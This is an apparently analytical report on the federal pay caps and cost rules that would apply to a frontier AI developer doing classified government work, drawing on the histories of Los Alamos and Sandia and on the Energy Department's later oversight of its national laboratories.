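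Anthropic's listing gave its staff a market for their shares, but it also matters under the rules on foreign ownership. A private company can choose who buys in a tender offer, whereas anyone may buy shares on the Nasdaq. The danger to a clearance is probably small in Anthropic's case, because public shareholders have so little power. The seven founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so a foreign fund could buy a large stake and still be unable to outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, elects four of the seven directors.

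### The government's limits on pay

A federal employee on the General Schedule, the main civil-service pay scale, could earn at most $195,200 in 2025, though a few special programs pay more. The official rate for a deputy cabinet secretary was $225,700. Contractors are not bound by these salaries. The main exception is research funded by Health and Human Services, to which Congress applies the deputy secretary's rate. According to the accounting firm Aprio, the government will not reimburse direct labor costs above $225,700 on that research, or the overhead on the excess. This limit would not apply to an AI project with a different sponsor.

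The limit that matters for most contractors is the compensation cap. Congress set it at $487,000 per employee per year for contracts awarded from June 24, 2014, and tied it to the Employment Cost Index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of what workers cost their employers. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) gives the formula:

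New cap = previous cap × (1 + growth of the index over the year to September), rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

The cap rose from $646,000 in 2024 to $671,000 in 2025 because the index grew by 3.9 percent. In recent years the Defense Contract Audit Agency had published a figure in December, but it did not do so for 2026. Shire and Buchanan (2026) calculated a cap of $695,000 for their consulting firm's clients in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*. They multiplied $671,000 by the ratio of the September 2025 index value (172.905) to the value a year earlier (167.0). Aprio had projected the same amount. Both figures are unofficial, though the arithmetic makes a different answer unlikely.

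The cap rises only as fast as the index, which tracks the pay of all civilian workers. Anthropic's personnel costs were 3.5 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Much of that increase came from new hires, but no index of ordinary wages could keep up with pay for AI researchers.

At most agencies, older versions of the cap covered only a contractor's senior executives. The current cap covers every employee and applies to nonprofits too. The Energy Department also approves some salaries at its laboratories.

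Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2016), the cap covers the year's wages, salary, bonuses, deferred compensation and employer contributions to defined contribution pension plans. Pay under the cap may still not be reimbursed, because auditors can object that it is unreasonable for the person's role and experience or for the market. A frontier developer could respond with evidence of what its competitors offer, and that evidence is good for salaries of half a million dollars.

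For an ordinary defense contractor, the cap mostly affects executive pay. At an AI developer, it could apply to hundreds of researchers. The company would have to identify each researcher's pay above the cap and exclude it from both its overhead rates and its direct charges. Forvis' *OFPP Updates Contractor Compensation Cap for 2024* (2024) warns that contractors who fail to remove such costs risk penalties. The process is more tedious than difficult, but it means opening the payroll to government auditors, and a company that has never done cost-based government work would need new accounting systems.

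### The exception for scientists and engineers

Congress lets the head of an agency make "narrowly targeted exceptions for scientists, engineers, or other specialists" to the cap after determining that the agency needs the exceptions to keep its access to certain skills. For each excepted employee, the agency must consider at least the person's duties and taxpayer-funded pay. The director of the Office of Management and Budget must report to Congress on the exceptions in effect.

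Frontier AI researchers seem to be the kind of people Congress meant the exceptions for. An agency could probably justify exceptions for a team of 20 whose skills it cannot find elsewhere. Justifying them for a workforce of thousands would be much harder, because the law allows only narrow exceptions and the agency has to weigh each person's pay. Exceptions would also be politically awkward, since Congress would learn that an official had signed a document letting a contractor charge taxpayers several times the President's salary for one employee.

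An exception also lifts only the cap. Other rules decide whether the government will pay for shares at all.

### Shares as a contract cost

Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) 31.205-6 governs the pay that a contractor can charge to a federal contract. Before the 2025 overhaul, a contractor could not charge pay whose value depended on changes in its share price, such as stock options, or cash paid to an employee in place of such options. It could in principle charge for shares it gave to an employee, at their fair market value on the first date when the number of shares was known. The rest of this section assumes that agencies still draw this distinction.

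If a contractor could charge what an option was worth when the employee used it, the government's bill would rise with the stock market. At Anthropic, for example, an option to buy at $1.30 was worth almost $82 at the offer price of $83, though the employee's work had not become more expensive. If the grant is valued at the start instead, the government would pay a known amount, and the employee and the shareholders would take the later gains and losses.

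Restricted stock units (RSUs) probably belong with the grants, because the company fixes the number of shares when it makes the award. But they would also count toward the cap on reimbursable compensation, as deferred compensation or a bonus. A researcher's $500,000 salary leaves less than $200,000 under that cap.

### Why fixed-price contracts mostly escape

The FAR's cost rules apply when the government reimburses costs or analyzes them to set a price. Under a fixed-price contract for a commercial product, officials normally judge the price by competition or by what other customers pay, so they don't need to know what the developer's researchers earn. When an agency buys access to an AI model on the same terms as a bank or a hospital, the price includes a tiny fraction of the researchers' pay, along with computing costs and the company's profit.

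The cap still applies to a fixed-price contract if officials set the price by examining the contractor's estimated costs, because the cost principles then apply. Officials would probably do this for a custom product with only one possible supplier, which may well describe a classified AI model. A commenter on the 2014 version of the rule wanted the government to state this explicitly, arguing that contractors would otherwise evade the cap. The agencies replied that the existing rules already covered the point. The cap also applies to time-and-materials contracts, under which the government pays by the hour.

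The FAR's cost principles do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements. An agreement that pays by milestone need not address salaries. One that reimburses costs needs to define which costs count, and the agency may ask for the FAR's definition. An AI developer with strong bargaining power could refuse.

### One researcher under two contracts

The table assumes a researcher who earns $500,000 in salary and $2.5 million in shares, valued on the day the company awarded them, and who works for a full year on one government contract. It uses the unofficial 2026 cap of $695,000.

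| Contract and form of share pay | Government pays toward her $3 million | Developer and its shareholders bear |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement, stock options | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| Cost-reimbursement, stock grants | Up to $695,000 | At least $2.305 million |
| Cost-reimbursement, stock grants, with an exception to the cap | Up to $3 million, if auditors accept it as reasonable | Whatever the auditors reject |
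| Fixed-price, with no analysis of costs | Whatever the agreed price covers | The rest, or nothing if the price is high enough |

Under the ordinary cost-reimbursement rules, the government would pay between 17 and 23 percent of her total. The developer could also earn a fixed fee, which federal law limits to 15 percent of the estimated cost for research, or about $104,000 on $695,000. But the fee is based on the estimated cost of the whole contract, which for AI work would include a great deal of computing. If that cost were $100 million, the fee could reach $15 million. That would be enough to cover the unreimbursed pay of six such researchers, but it would leave the developer almost no profit.

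Under a fixed-price contract, whether the developer recovers a researcher's pay depends on the price it negotiates and on how the work goes. Suppose the price is $4 million, the researcher earns $3 million a year, and the developer has $500,000 of other costs. If she finishes in a year, the developer recovers her full pay and keeps $500,000. If she needs 18 months, her pay comes to $4.5 million and the developer loses $1 million. The government has no interest in her shares in either case.

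The loss of $2.3 million or more per researcher under the cost-reimbursement rules is less harmful than its size suggests, because the unreimbursed part is almost exactly the part that the developer pays in shares. Issuing shares uses no cash. It leaves the existing owners with a slightly smaller portion of the company, which they may accept if they expect the researcher to make the company more valuable. Her salary, which does use cash, is well under the cap. A developer could therefore keep its pay intact on a cost-reimbursement contract as long as investors wanted its shares, and some defense companies already reward their cleared staff this way. Nonprofit research centers have no shares to issue, so the cap comes much closer to limiting what they can pay.

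Whether a developer could absorb the shortfall also depends on the size of the project. A hundred researchers like her would leave about $230 million a year unreimbursed, which Anthropic could absorb, having taken in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the government took over all of a developer's work on a cost-reimbursement basis, the shortfall would be much larger. Anthropic's share-based pay, excluding RSUs, was running at about $4.4 billion a year in the third quarter, and the government would refuse to reimburse most of it. The shares would also lose much of their appeal, because investors value them for the growth of the commercial business, and a company whose profit could not exceed a fee on its costs would offer little growth.

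## Los Alamos and Sandia: secret laboratories run by outside organizations

Most of the scientists who designed the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos worked for the University of California, not the Army. In 1949 the government asked the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran most of the country's telephone network, to take over Sandia, the laboratory that turned those designs into weapons the military could store and use. Neither operator ran its laboratory for profit, so there were no laboratory profits to share with the staff.

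### Why the Army hired a university

In 1942 physicists at several universities were studying the fast neutrons that make a bomb explode, each group under its own contract. John Manley, who coordinated the experiments, decided within about a month that this arrangement would not work. He could not discuss secret results by telephone, and physicists disliked writing reports in the middle of an experiment, according to Seidel's *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (1992). That September the project's leaders planned a single laboratory in a remote place. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's bomb program, chose the Berkeley physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct it.

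Groves wanted the scientists to become Army officers. Oppenheimer accepted this at first, according to *Establishing Los Alamos*, a history from the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI). He changed his mind when he tried to recruit Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both thought a military environment was bad for research. A physicist in uniform might have to accept a superior officer's answer to a scientific question.

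Groves had to take the objection seriously because the country's best physicists already had other war work and, as civilians, could choose their jobs. He told Robert Sproul, president of the University of California, that he had a "big problem in getting good people." Seidel thinks the physicists were more willing to work for a university than for the Army or an industrial firm.

Groves and James Conant, one of the government's chief science administrators, set out a compromise in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943). The laboratory would begin with civilian staff under a contract with the university. The scientists and engineers would become officers when the work grew more dangerous and needed tighter security, but not before January 1944. Bacher agreed to come but submitted a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and served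 as a consultant. The Army never carried out the second stage. According to the official record, *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the problems the Army had expected with a civilian laboratory did not appear.

Seidel calls the university's contract an afterthought because Groves already had a site, equipment and many of the people. Robert Underhill negotiated for the university's governing board, the Regents, but nobody told him or the Regents what the project was for. He heard that it would never employ more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. Sproul once speculated in public that it might be a "death ray," according to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018).

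In practice the university hired the civilians and bought the supplies. It ordered many of the supplies through an office in Los Angeles, because anyone who saw what Los Alamos was buying might work out what it was making. Also for secrecy, the university had nobody on site with as much authority as Oppenheimer or the Army commander.

Groves and Conant also placed personnel matters, including salaries, under the contract, on terms much like those of the government's other wartime research contracts with universities. That kept the scientists off the Army's pay scale and out of the civil service. But the university was spending government money and had no reason to bid up salaries. Many of the scientists were on leave from other universities, so their pay was probably close to academic pay.

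### Free discussion behind a fence

The rest of the bomb program used compartmentation, telling workers only what their task required. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted had already worked under such rules on other war projects, and they strongly opposed compartmentation.

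They argued on practical grounds that nobody could say in advance who needed to know what, because physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve problems together that none of them could predict. They also had to finish the design by the time the factories had produced enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb.

Groves and Oppenheimer settled the dispute by letting the scientists talk freely inside the laboratory and restricting their contact with everyone else. This was one reason for choosing an isolated mesa about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe. The Army fenced and guarded the whole community and put a second fence around the laboratory buildings. Hawkins and colleagues explain that isolation was meant to stop secrets from spreading through social and professional contacts.

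Oppenheimer also took charge of security policy for the scientific staff, and a military intelligence officer advised him. This assured the scientists that the Army would not control what they told one another. He held weekly colloquia for the senior scientists, which would have broken the rules almost anywhere else in the program.

A crisis in 1944 shows why this freedom was valuable. Los Alamos had planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of the metal into another. In August, tests showed that reactor-made plutonium contained an isotope that would set off the chain reaction too early. The laboratory had to switch to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium sphere from all sides. Implosion had been the work of one small group, and Seidel describes how it grew to occupy two new divisions. The bomb was ready less than eleven months after the reorganization. So many people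 probably could not have changed jobs that quickly if each had known only one part of the design.

The openness also helped spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Fences don't stop trusted insiders, and an insider who attends every seminar can give away far more than one who knows only a single component.

A frontier AI developer could copy this arrangement by clearing a whole research team, cutting it off from outside networks and letting its members talk freely with each other. That would suit AI research better than dividing a model's design among people who aren't allowed to discuss their work. But each member would then know enough about the training methods to be worth recruiting as a spy. The team would also have to accept the kind of isolation that Los Alamos imposed in wartime, and Dean Ball's remark about engineers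 and rural North Dakota suggests that they would resist it.

### The university's reluctant stay

The Regents did not want to keep Los Alamos after the war. As early as March 1944, Underhill told Oppenheimer to plan to wind it down. He later gave notice that the contract would end in June 1947. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, had taken over the laboratory from the Army, and it persuaded him to extend the contract for a year.

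Ernest Lawrence, who ran the university's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, had reason to keep the AEC happy because he wanted $9.6 million from it for a new particle accelerator, the Bevatron. He was competing with Brookhaven, an AEC laboratory in New York. Underhill told Sproul that the Regents might cooperate over Los Alamos if this helped the university get the accelerator. In January 1948 the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, promised Sproul that the university would merely act as the commission's agent. The university stayed, and Lawrence got his accelerator, which was part of the bargain in addition to what the AEC paid the university for running Los Alamos.

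The university did little to manage the laboratory in the decades that followed. The government had picked the laboratory's first postwar director without consulting the university. In 1970 a faculty committee called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord." Seidel judged in 1992 that it supplied purchasing and personnel services but did not direct the work in any meaningful way.

The university's role as employer still had some value to the staff, because the Energy Department, which later inherited the laboratories, could not fire university employees. Pelfrey describes a long period in which the department set the goals and the scientists had broad freedom over how to reach them. "Private management" at Los Alamos therefore mostly meant management by the laboratory's own scientists, with the university standing between them and the government. An AI developer's executives would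 hardly be content with a role as limited as the university's.

### A telephone company takes over Sandia

Sandia began in 1945 as Z Division, a branch of Los Alamos near Albuquerque that assembled bombs and made parts for them. Officials who inspected the weapons sites in 1946 and 1947 had assumed there was a large stockpile and were shocked to find there wasn't. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) recounts that David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, wanted a production center with factory management. The Regents wanted to be rid of Sandia because they thought a university should not work on ordnance in peacetime. The scientists on Los Alamos's technical board agreed that the university could not supply the engineering and commercial management Sandia needed.

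AT&T owned both a famous research organization, Bell Telephone Laboratories, and a large manufacturer, Western Electric. On May 13, 1949, Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, describing the job of running Sandia as a chance to render "an exceptional service in the national interest." Lilienthal had supplied the drafts.

Four months before the request, the Justice Department had sued AT&T under antitrust law to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, which would have broken up the combination that made AT&T attractive to the AEC. When Lilienthal visited Wilson on May 30, Wilson raised the lawsuit, his wish to take no fee and the company's existing load of defense work, according to Sandia Lab News (2019). He wanted an assurance that running Sandia would not count against AT&T in court, and he wanted the record to show that the government had approached the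 company.

Justice Department officials told the AEC's lawyers that they saw no antitrust objection to the contract. Wilson noted privately that Lilienthal had also hinted that the department would not press its case. Furman doubts that AT&T took Sandia as part of a deal over the lawsuit. The department refused to postpone the suit, although the suit did not move forward until 1951. In 1956 AT&T had to accept strict regulation, but it kept Western Electric, and the Defense Department took its side in the later antitrust battles. Furman wrote her history for Sandia while AT&T still ran it, so she may have judged the company's motives generously. Even without an explicit bargain, AT&T had good reason to do the government a favor, because it was a regulated monopoly that the government was suing.

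### What AT&T gained by refusing a fee

Wilson insisted on a contract with no profit and no fee because he did not want critics to accuse AT&T of making money from weapons, as they had accused the chemical company DuPont after the First World War. General James McCormack of the AEC would have preferred to pay a fee, arguing that the commission could then criticize AT&T's work and "make AT&T pay for blunders."

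Fred Lack, who negotiated for Western Electric, insisted on no fee and asked for freedom in return. When an AEC lawyer arrived with what McCormack remembered as a "fat contract draft," Lack said about a page should be enough. He also rejected a detailed section on costs. The two sides agreed that AT&T would run Sandia according to "good industrial practice," which left most decisions to the company.

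McCormack had recognized that a fee gives the customer a way to punish the contractor. The Energy Department had the same idea around 1991, when it proposed larger fees for the University of California's laboratories. The Regents heard that this was how one treated a defense contractor. AT&T could afford to refuse a fee because its telephone business paid its shareholders, whereas a frontier AI developer's investors are counting on growth.

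Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, which took over the laboratory on November 1, 1949. Of the laboratory's 1,742 employees that day, only 14 came from the Bell System. The contract let Sandia borrow managers, accountants, purchasing specialists and engineers from anywhere in the company for as long as it needed them. Their number rose to about 70 by April 1953 and was down to 13 in 1987, when Sandia employed 8,200 people. Most of them held senior jobs. By 1987, seven of Sandia's presidents had come from Bell Laboratories and two from Western Electric.

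AT&T brought a way of running a technical organization and some people who knew how to do it, while most of the workforce stayed the same. This would be a poor model for a government that wanted a frontier developer's help. The developer could easily lend 14 managers, but the government would probably want the researchers, whom the developer needs for its own models.

In May 1992 AT&T announced that it would stop managing Sandia when its contract ended in September 1993. Sandia vice president C. Paul Robinson called the decision "clearly a surprise," according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*. The 1984 breakup of the Bell System was probably a major reason. AT&T no longer had a national monopoly to protect, and its competitors were not giving their managers' time to the government for free. Furman had written a few years earlier that the contract offered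 AT&T little except government goodwill, which was worth less once the company had lost the fight against its breakup.

### Money, liability and inventions

The terms of the two contracts were similar in outline, though AT&T bargained harder over the details.

| | Los Alamos under the University of California | Sandia under AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator brought | An employer that scientists would accept, and staff for hiring and purchasing | Senior managers, specialists on loan and industrial methods |
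| What it received | A modest fixed payment toward its costs | Its costs, without profit or fee |
| Who bore the risk | Mainly the government, under a principle of "no gain/no loss" | The government, even if the contractor was negligent |
| Who controlled inventions | The government, until laws of the 1980s gave contractors more rights | The government, with a non-exclusive license for AT&T |
| What staff had in place of shares | The wartime mission, outstanding colleagues, rare equipment and university employment | A national mission, steady work and access to Bell System expertise |

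Universities could make some money from wartime research. On its other war contracts, the University of California first charged the government an extra 50 percent for overhead, which was cut to 30 percent in 1942. Seidel reports that these charges brought in $2.5 million more than the university's expected costs. The university could put half of the excess into its pension system, and it returned the rest. Staff on secret university contracts evidently kept earning ordinary retirement benefits, a modest attraction compared with temporary war work.

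Liability was a harder problem because a weapons accident could have bankrupted any operator. Underwriters avoid insuring against nuclear disasters because they are rare but potentially ruinous, as *Weekly Document Insuring the Bomb 1944* (2012) explains. The Regents told Underhill to look into the university's possible liabilities before he agreed that it would run Los Alamos. For Sandia, AT&T's lawyers demanded that the government pay for any deaths, injuries, property damage and legal costs arising from the work. They worried that a promise limited to the money Congress had already provided might be "wholly inadequate for the sort of disaster that is possible."

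The government took on AT&T's liability to outsiders, even for accidents caused by the company's own negligence. The contract's $10 million spending limit did not apply to these claims, though Congress might have had to vote more money to pay them. AT&T could lose reimbursement only for "willful misconduct or bad faith" by the officers who controlled the company. The AEC asked the Comptroller General, who ruled on the legality of federal spending, and he did not object.

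A frontier developer asked to build a dangerous model in secret would probably want the same protection, and the Sandia contract is a good precedent. It is also a reason for caution, because AT&T had no profit to gain from cutting corners there. If a developer could sell what it learned on the project, protection against its own negligence would let it keep the gains from taking risks while taxpayers covered the losses.

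The rules on inventions would suit an AI company much less well. Sandia's employees had to sign patent agreements and report to the AEC whatever they invented at work. The commission alone decided whether to seek a patent and who would own it. Employees who wanted a patent in their own name needed a waiver. AT&T received a license to use the government's patents on Sandia inventions, but others could get one too. AT&T also let the government use Western Electric's patents in nuclear weapons without charge. Until 1983 AT&T could sell Sandia only communications equipment.

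AT&T could accept this because its profits came from telephones, and little that Sandia invented would have affected whether it kept its customers. But a new way to train AI models is useful for both secret and commercial models. If the government owned the methods that a developer's classified team invented, the developer might have to pay its best people to do research that its competitors could license. If the methods were also classified, the developer could not use them in its public products.

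### Would AI researchers come on these terms?

The obvious objection to the comparison is that Los Alamos and Sandia never had to compete with pay as high as Anthropic's. Physicists in 1943 could work at a university or on another war project, and neither would have made them rich. A researcher who left Anthropic for a laboratory without shares would give up, on average, more than $800,000 a year in stock.

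But people also accepted hardship to work at Los Alamos. The first families lived in crowded ranches around Santa Fe, with poor kitchens and unreliable cars. Lunch in winter was a sandwich brought up the mountain by a vehicle that sometimes broke down. Hawkins and colleagues write that the scientists largely overcame the isolation and restrictions because the work interested them and they recognized its importance. Some AI researchers might feel the same about a project they believed would decide who controlled the most powerful technology in the world.

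The wartime record supports this only in part. In January 1943 Oppenheimer told Conant that, of the men he had approached, only Bacher had agreed to come, according to another account by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. When recruits hesitated, Groves or Conant wrote to tell them how important their sacrifice was, and some still refused. A group from Princeton joined together after Lawrence canceled the group's project; one member remembered it as a research team "without a problem." The laboratory had the most trouble finding technicians and administrators, to whom the isolation mattered more. An AI project would also need many such people, including engineers to keep its computers running.

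The equipment at Los Alamos was a strong attraction, partly because the government had taken it from elsewhere. The laboratory got Harvard's cyclotron, two accelerators from Wisconsin and another from Illinois, and some of the groups that had used these machines moved with them. Today's equivalent is a very large computing cluster, which frontier developers already have. A government laboratory would need to build or take over a cluster at least as good before equipment could draw researchers away from a company.

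Sandia is better evidence for a project in peacetime. It grew to nearly five times its original size under AT&T without offering employees a stake in its success. Western Electric bought Sandia Corporation's 100 shares for $1,000, and they could never earn a profit. Sandia put the money into savings bonds, and in 1979 its staff showed a visiting United States marshal a $1,000 bond and told him it was everything the corporation owned. Engineers came for interesting work and a secure career, at a time when few other employers offered them stock that could make them rich.

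## How the Energy Department's laboratories lost management autonomy

AT&T ran Sandia under a contract that left most decisions to the company. The basic legal form has hardly changed, but the Energy Department now approves pay increases at its laboratories, grades their performance every year and keeps federal supervisors on or near each site.

The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015), a nine-member panel created by Congress, describes this form as a bargain in which the government decides what the laboratories should achieve and the contractor decides how. The department chooses and pays for the programs and monitors the risks. The contractor hires the people, picks the methods and uses its own management practices. An AI developer would care most about the contractor's role, because it covers pay, hiring, internal rules and most technical choices.

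### The steps that narrowed the bargain

The laboratories first lost autonomy through environmental and safety enforcement. For most of the Cold War, the Energy Department and its predecessors policed their own sites, and secrecy kept outsiders away. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to review safety at the nuclear weapons sites. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Energy Secretary James Watkins then sent "tiger teams" of inspectors through the department's sites, including the laboratories. Managers now had to produce good science and also prove that they had followed written procedures.

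According to Gallo, a Senate subcommittee also complained in 1992 that weak accounting and auditing controls had let FFRDCs waste millions of dollars. In the early 1990s the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, put the Energy Department's contract management on its list of programs at high risk of fraud, waste and mismanagement.

Security became the next concern in 1999, when Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who worked on weapons software, amid suspicion that he had given China the design of an advanced warhead. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts over his copying of weapons files, but never with spying. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secrets.

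A presidential advisory panel led by former senator Warren Rudman blamed the department's management for lax security and wanted a more independent agency to run the weapons program. In the autumn of 1999, before Lee's indictment, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department that took charge of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The NNSA was supposed to give these laboratories a clearer line of command, but the department kept its own headquarters staff for safety and security, so the laboratories had to satisfy two sets of officials.

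A few months after the agency opened in 2000, Los Alamos discovered that two computer hard drives with nuclear weapons data were missing. They were later found behind a photocopier. In 2004 a laser partly blinded a student there, classified disks seemed to have disappeared, and the laboratory stopped work. Gallo, citing the trade publication Greenwire, says the shutdown lasted seven months and cost $370 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the missing disks had never existed, because staff had created inventory labels without creating the disks. The record-keeping was bad enough to justify concern, even though nothing had been stolen.

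### Companies, competition and larger fees

The government responded to the troubles at Los Alamos by changing the operator. From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress's annual spending laws required the department to open its laboratory contracts to competition unless the Secretary granted a waiver. In 2006 the University of California, which had run Los Alamos alone since 1943, began running it with Bechtel and two other engineering companies. A similar consortium took over Livermore in 2007. The government hoped that industrial managers would improve safety and security, and that a larger fee would give it something to withhold if they didn't, the same leverage General McCormack had wanted over AT&T in 1949.

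The commission's figures show how large the fees at the weapons laboratories had become by 2015. That year, the average available fee across the laboratories was 1.76 percent of the money the department provided. The last column compares each fee with the pay of the researcher in the earlier example, who earned $3 million a year, at least $2.305 million of which the government would not reimburse.

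| Laboratory | Available award fee | Share of department funding | Such researchers whose shortfall the whole fee could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $63.4 million | 3.17 percent | 27 |
| Livermore | $45.9 million | 3.83 percent | 19 |
| Sandia | $28.1 million | 1.56 percent | 12 |

These are upper limits, because an operator may not earn the full fee and must also use it for other costs that the government won't reimburse, such as scholarships and community contributions. The commission counts salary gaps among the proper uses of a fee, so an operator could supplement a few people's salaries, but it could not pay a large AI research team this way. The fee would also matter little to a frontier developer's shareholders, since Anthropic, at its 2026 rate, takes in $63.4 million in about half a day.

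Accidents continued under the new operators. Gallo reports that Los Alamos mishandled hazardous waste and that nine workers were injured during maintenance of an electrical substation. In 2018 the department gave the Los Alamos contract to Triad National Security, a partnership of the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Journalists asked how much would improve, since the University of California had also been part of the previous team. Honeywell replaced Lockheed Martin as Sandia's operator in 2017.

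In 2009 the Energy Department wrote that most contractors chosen through competition had not outperformed the ones they replaced, and that any improvements might have happened anyway. A competition took about 18 months of its staff's time, and each bidder spent $3 million to $5 million. From then on the department decided case by case whether to open a contract to competition. GAO's *Federally Funded Research Centers* (2014) found that the department had opened six of its 16 FFRDC contracts to competition since 2004 and replaced the operator four times. The Defense Department had kept the same contractor at all ten of its centers since their founding. An AI company that agreed to run an Energy Department laboratory would have to plan for the possibility of losing the contract.

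### Who has to approve what

Managers at a laboratory often need agreement from several offices before they can act. The Energy Secretary's advisory board counted six groups with a managing role: the laboratory's director, the contractor, the headquarters offices that fund the work, the local site office, the service centers that supply specialists such as real estate lawyers, and the department's own inspectors. The 2015 commission repeats a common complaint that almost anyone in the chain can block a decision, but only the person at the top can approve it. Each layer also adds its own margin of safety.

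Laboratory staff see the site office more than any other part of this system. Its federal employees supervise the contract and inspect the work. At Livermore they made more than 1,000 walkthroughs a year, in addition to formal audits. The commission found that many site offices had far more oversight staff than other agencies used at their FFRDCs.

These officials enforce the department's orders, which the contract makes binding. Special rules make sense for plutonium or classified computers, which few ordinary standards cover. But the department also wrote its own rules for human resources, business services and construction. Some of its construction standards were older than the industry's, so a builder who followed current practice could put the laboratory in technical breach of its contract.

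Congress and the department also restrict how money can be spent. In fiscal year 2014 Congress gave the weapons program one appropriation, divided by law into 70 categories. The department split those into 321 accounting codes and then by location, which made 1,278 separate pots of money, or 2,369 including funds left from earlier years. NNSA could move up to $5 million or 10 percent, whichever was lower, between the main categories. Moving more required permission from Congress, which took three to six months. AI researchers whose experiment turned out to need twice the planned computing would not want to wait that long.

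The department reviews laboratory pay separately. The contractor legally sets salaries, but it must submit a compensation increase plan every year if it wants the department to reimburse the raises. According to GAO, officials compare the average pay of each group, such as managers or administrative staff, with market surveys. They also review the laboratory's whole pay system at least once during a contract. They approve the director's pay individually and treat the director's salary as the ceiling for the other senior executives. This system would make it hard to pay a researcher more than the director, even if no rule forbade it.

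These reviews kept pay well below the compensation cap. In fiscal year 2011, the best-paid executive earned less than $500,000 at 27 of the 30 centers GAO examined, which included all 16 of the Energy Department's. A leading AI researcher can now get that much in salary alone. Employees across the 30 centers cost an average of $135,694 in 2012, including benefits, which was 16 percent more than the $116,828 average for federal employees. Some of that difference may come from the centers having more scientists. Using contractors has given the laboratories somewhat more freedom to set pay than the civil service has, but far less than a frontier developer would need.

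The department also controls the laboratories through annual grades. Its Office of Science, which oversees ten of them, scores each against eight goals covering research, management and operations. The scores affect the operator's fee, the length of its contract and its chances of keeping the laboratory. The office publishes the grades, and an operator such as a university may care more about its reputation than the fee.

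Laboratory directors can still spend a limited share of their budget on new ideas of their own choosing, through laboratory-directed research and development. The commission considered this money important for keeping good staff and wanted Congress to restore the limit to a full 6 percent. Even that would be a small share for executives who now control their company's entire research budget.

### Checking decisions or checking systems

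In the older style of supervision, which officials call transactional oversight, they observe, review or approve particular activities one by one. Under a contractor assurance system, the laboratory instead collects data on its own safety, finances and security, tests its own controls and shares the results with the department. Officials then check whether that system finds problems, and they inspect mainly the riskiest work in person.

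The department began moving toward assurance systems in 2002, but the change was slow. In 2003 GAO's *External Regulation of DOE* described contractors at the science laboratories assessing their own safety while the department's field offices also tracked compliance through direct observation. By 2015 some site offices had halved their staff because they could rely on the laboratories' own reports.

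Assurance depends on laboratories reporting their failures honestly. For this reason, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013), a review written for Congress and the department by a panel of management experts, urged caution. According to Gallo's summary, it said that the laboratories' assurance systems varied in quality and that the department needed to verify that they could catch problems before they happened. GAO found in 2015 that NNSA had not fully worked out how its field offices should use information from these systems. NNSA also doubted that its laboratories' systems were mature enough to replace inspections.

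An AI developer would probably find an assurance system tolerable, since it resembles the internal audits that large companies already run. But the weapons laboratories, which are the ones set up for highly classified work, had the most duplicate inspections and the least trust in assurance.

### What the reviewers recommended

In a joint 2013 report, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation argued, as Gallo recounts, that department officials required advance approval for decisions that belonged to research teams and laboratory managers. Their main evidence was the hundreds of federal employees in site offices, whose reviews made routine business slower and more expensive. The Center for American Progress outlined an alternative in which the department would evaluate each contractor annually instead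 of directly overseeing every decision. A contractor that failed could face restrictions or lose its contract, but its mistakes would not lead to new rules for the other laboratories.

Congress commissioned its own study of the weapons program from a 12-member panel led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and the retired admiral Richard Mies. The panel reviewed earlier studies, visited sites, heard dozens of witnesses and compared NNSA with successful technical organizations in business and government. Augustine told Congress in March 2014 that the attempt to create a semi-autonomous agency had failed, according to the House Armed Services Committee record *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015). Mies said that over two decades, a trusted partnership with the laboratories had become an adversarial relationship between customer and contractor. He partly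 blamed the fees, because officials who must decide how much an operator has earned want evidence on every detail.

The panel's final report in November 2014 named five systemic problems, which a later National Academies study lists. They include a lack of attention from national leaders, overlapping headquarters staffs and burdensome transactional oversight. The panel did not think moving NNSA elsewhere in the government would solve these problems, because it considered the main faults cultural.

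Glauthier and Cohon (2016), co-chairs of the 2015 commission, told Congress that its members had visited all 17 national laboratories, including the one that federal employees run directly. The members had also heard 85 witnesses in public hearings and reviewed more than 50 earlier reports. The co-chairs blamed both the laboratories and the department. Some laboratories hid their contacts with Congress and other agencies, reported problems late and started new programs without telling the department. The department reacted with more milestones, spending limits and instructions.

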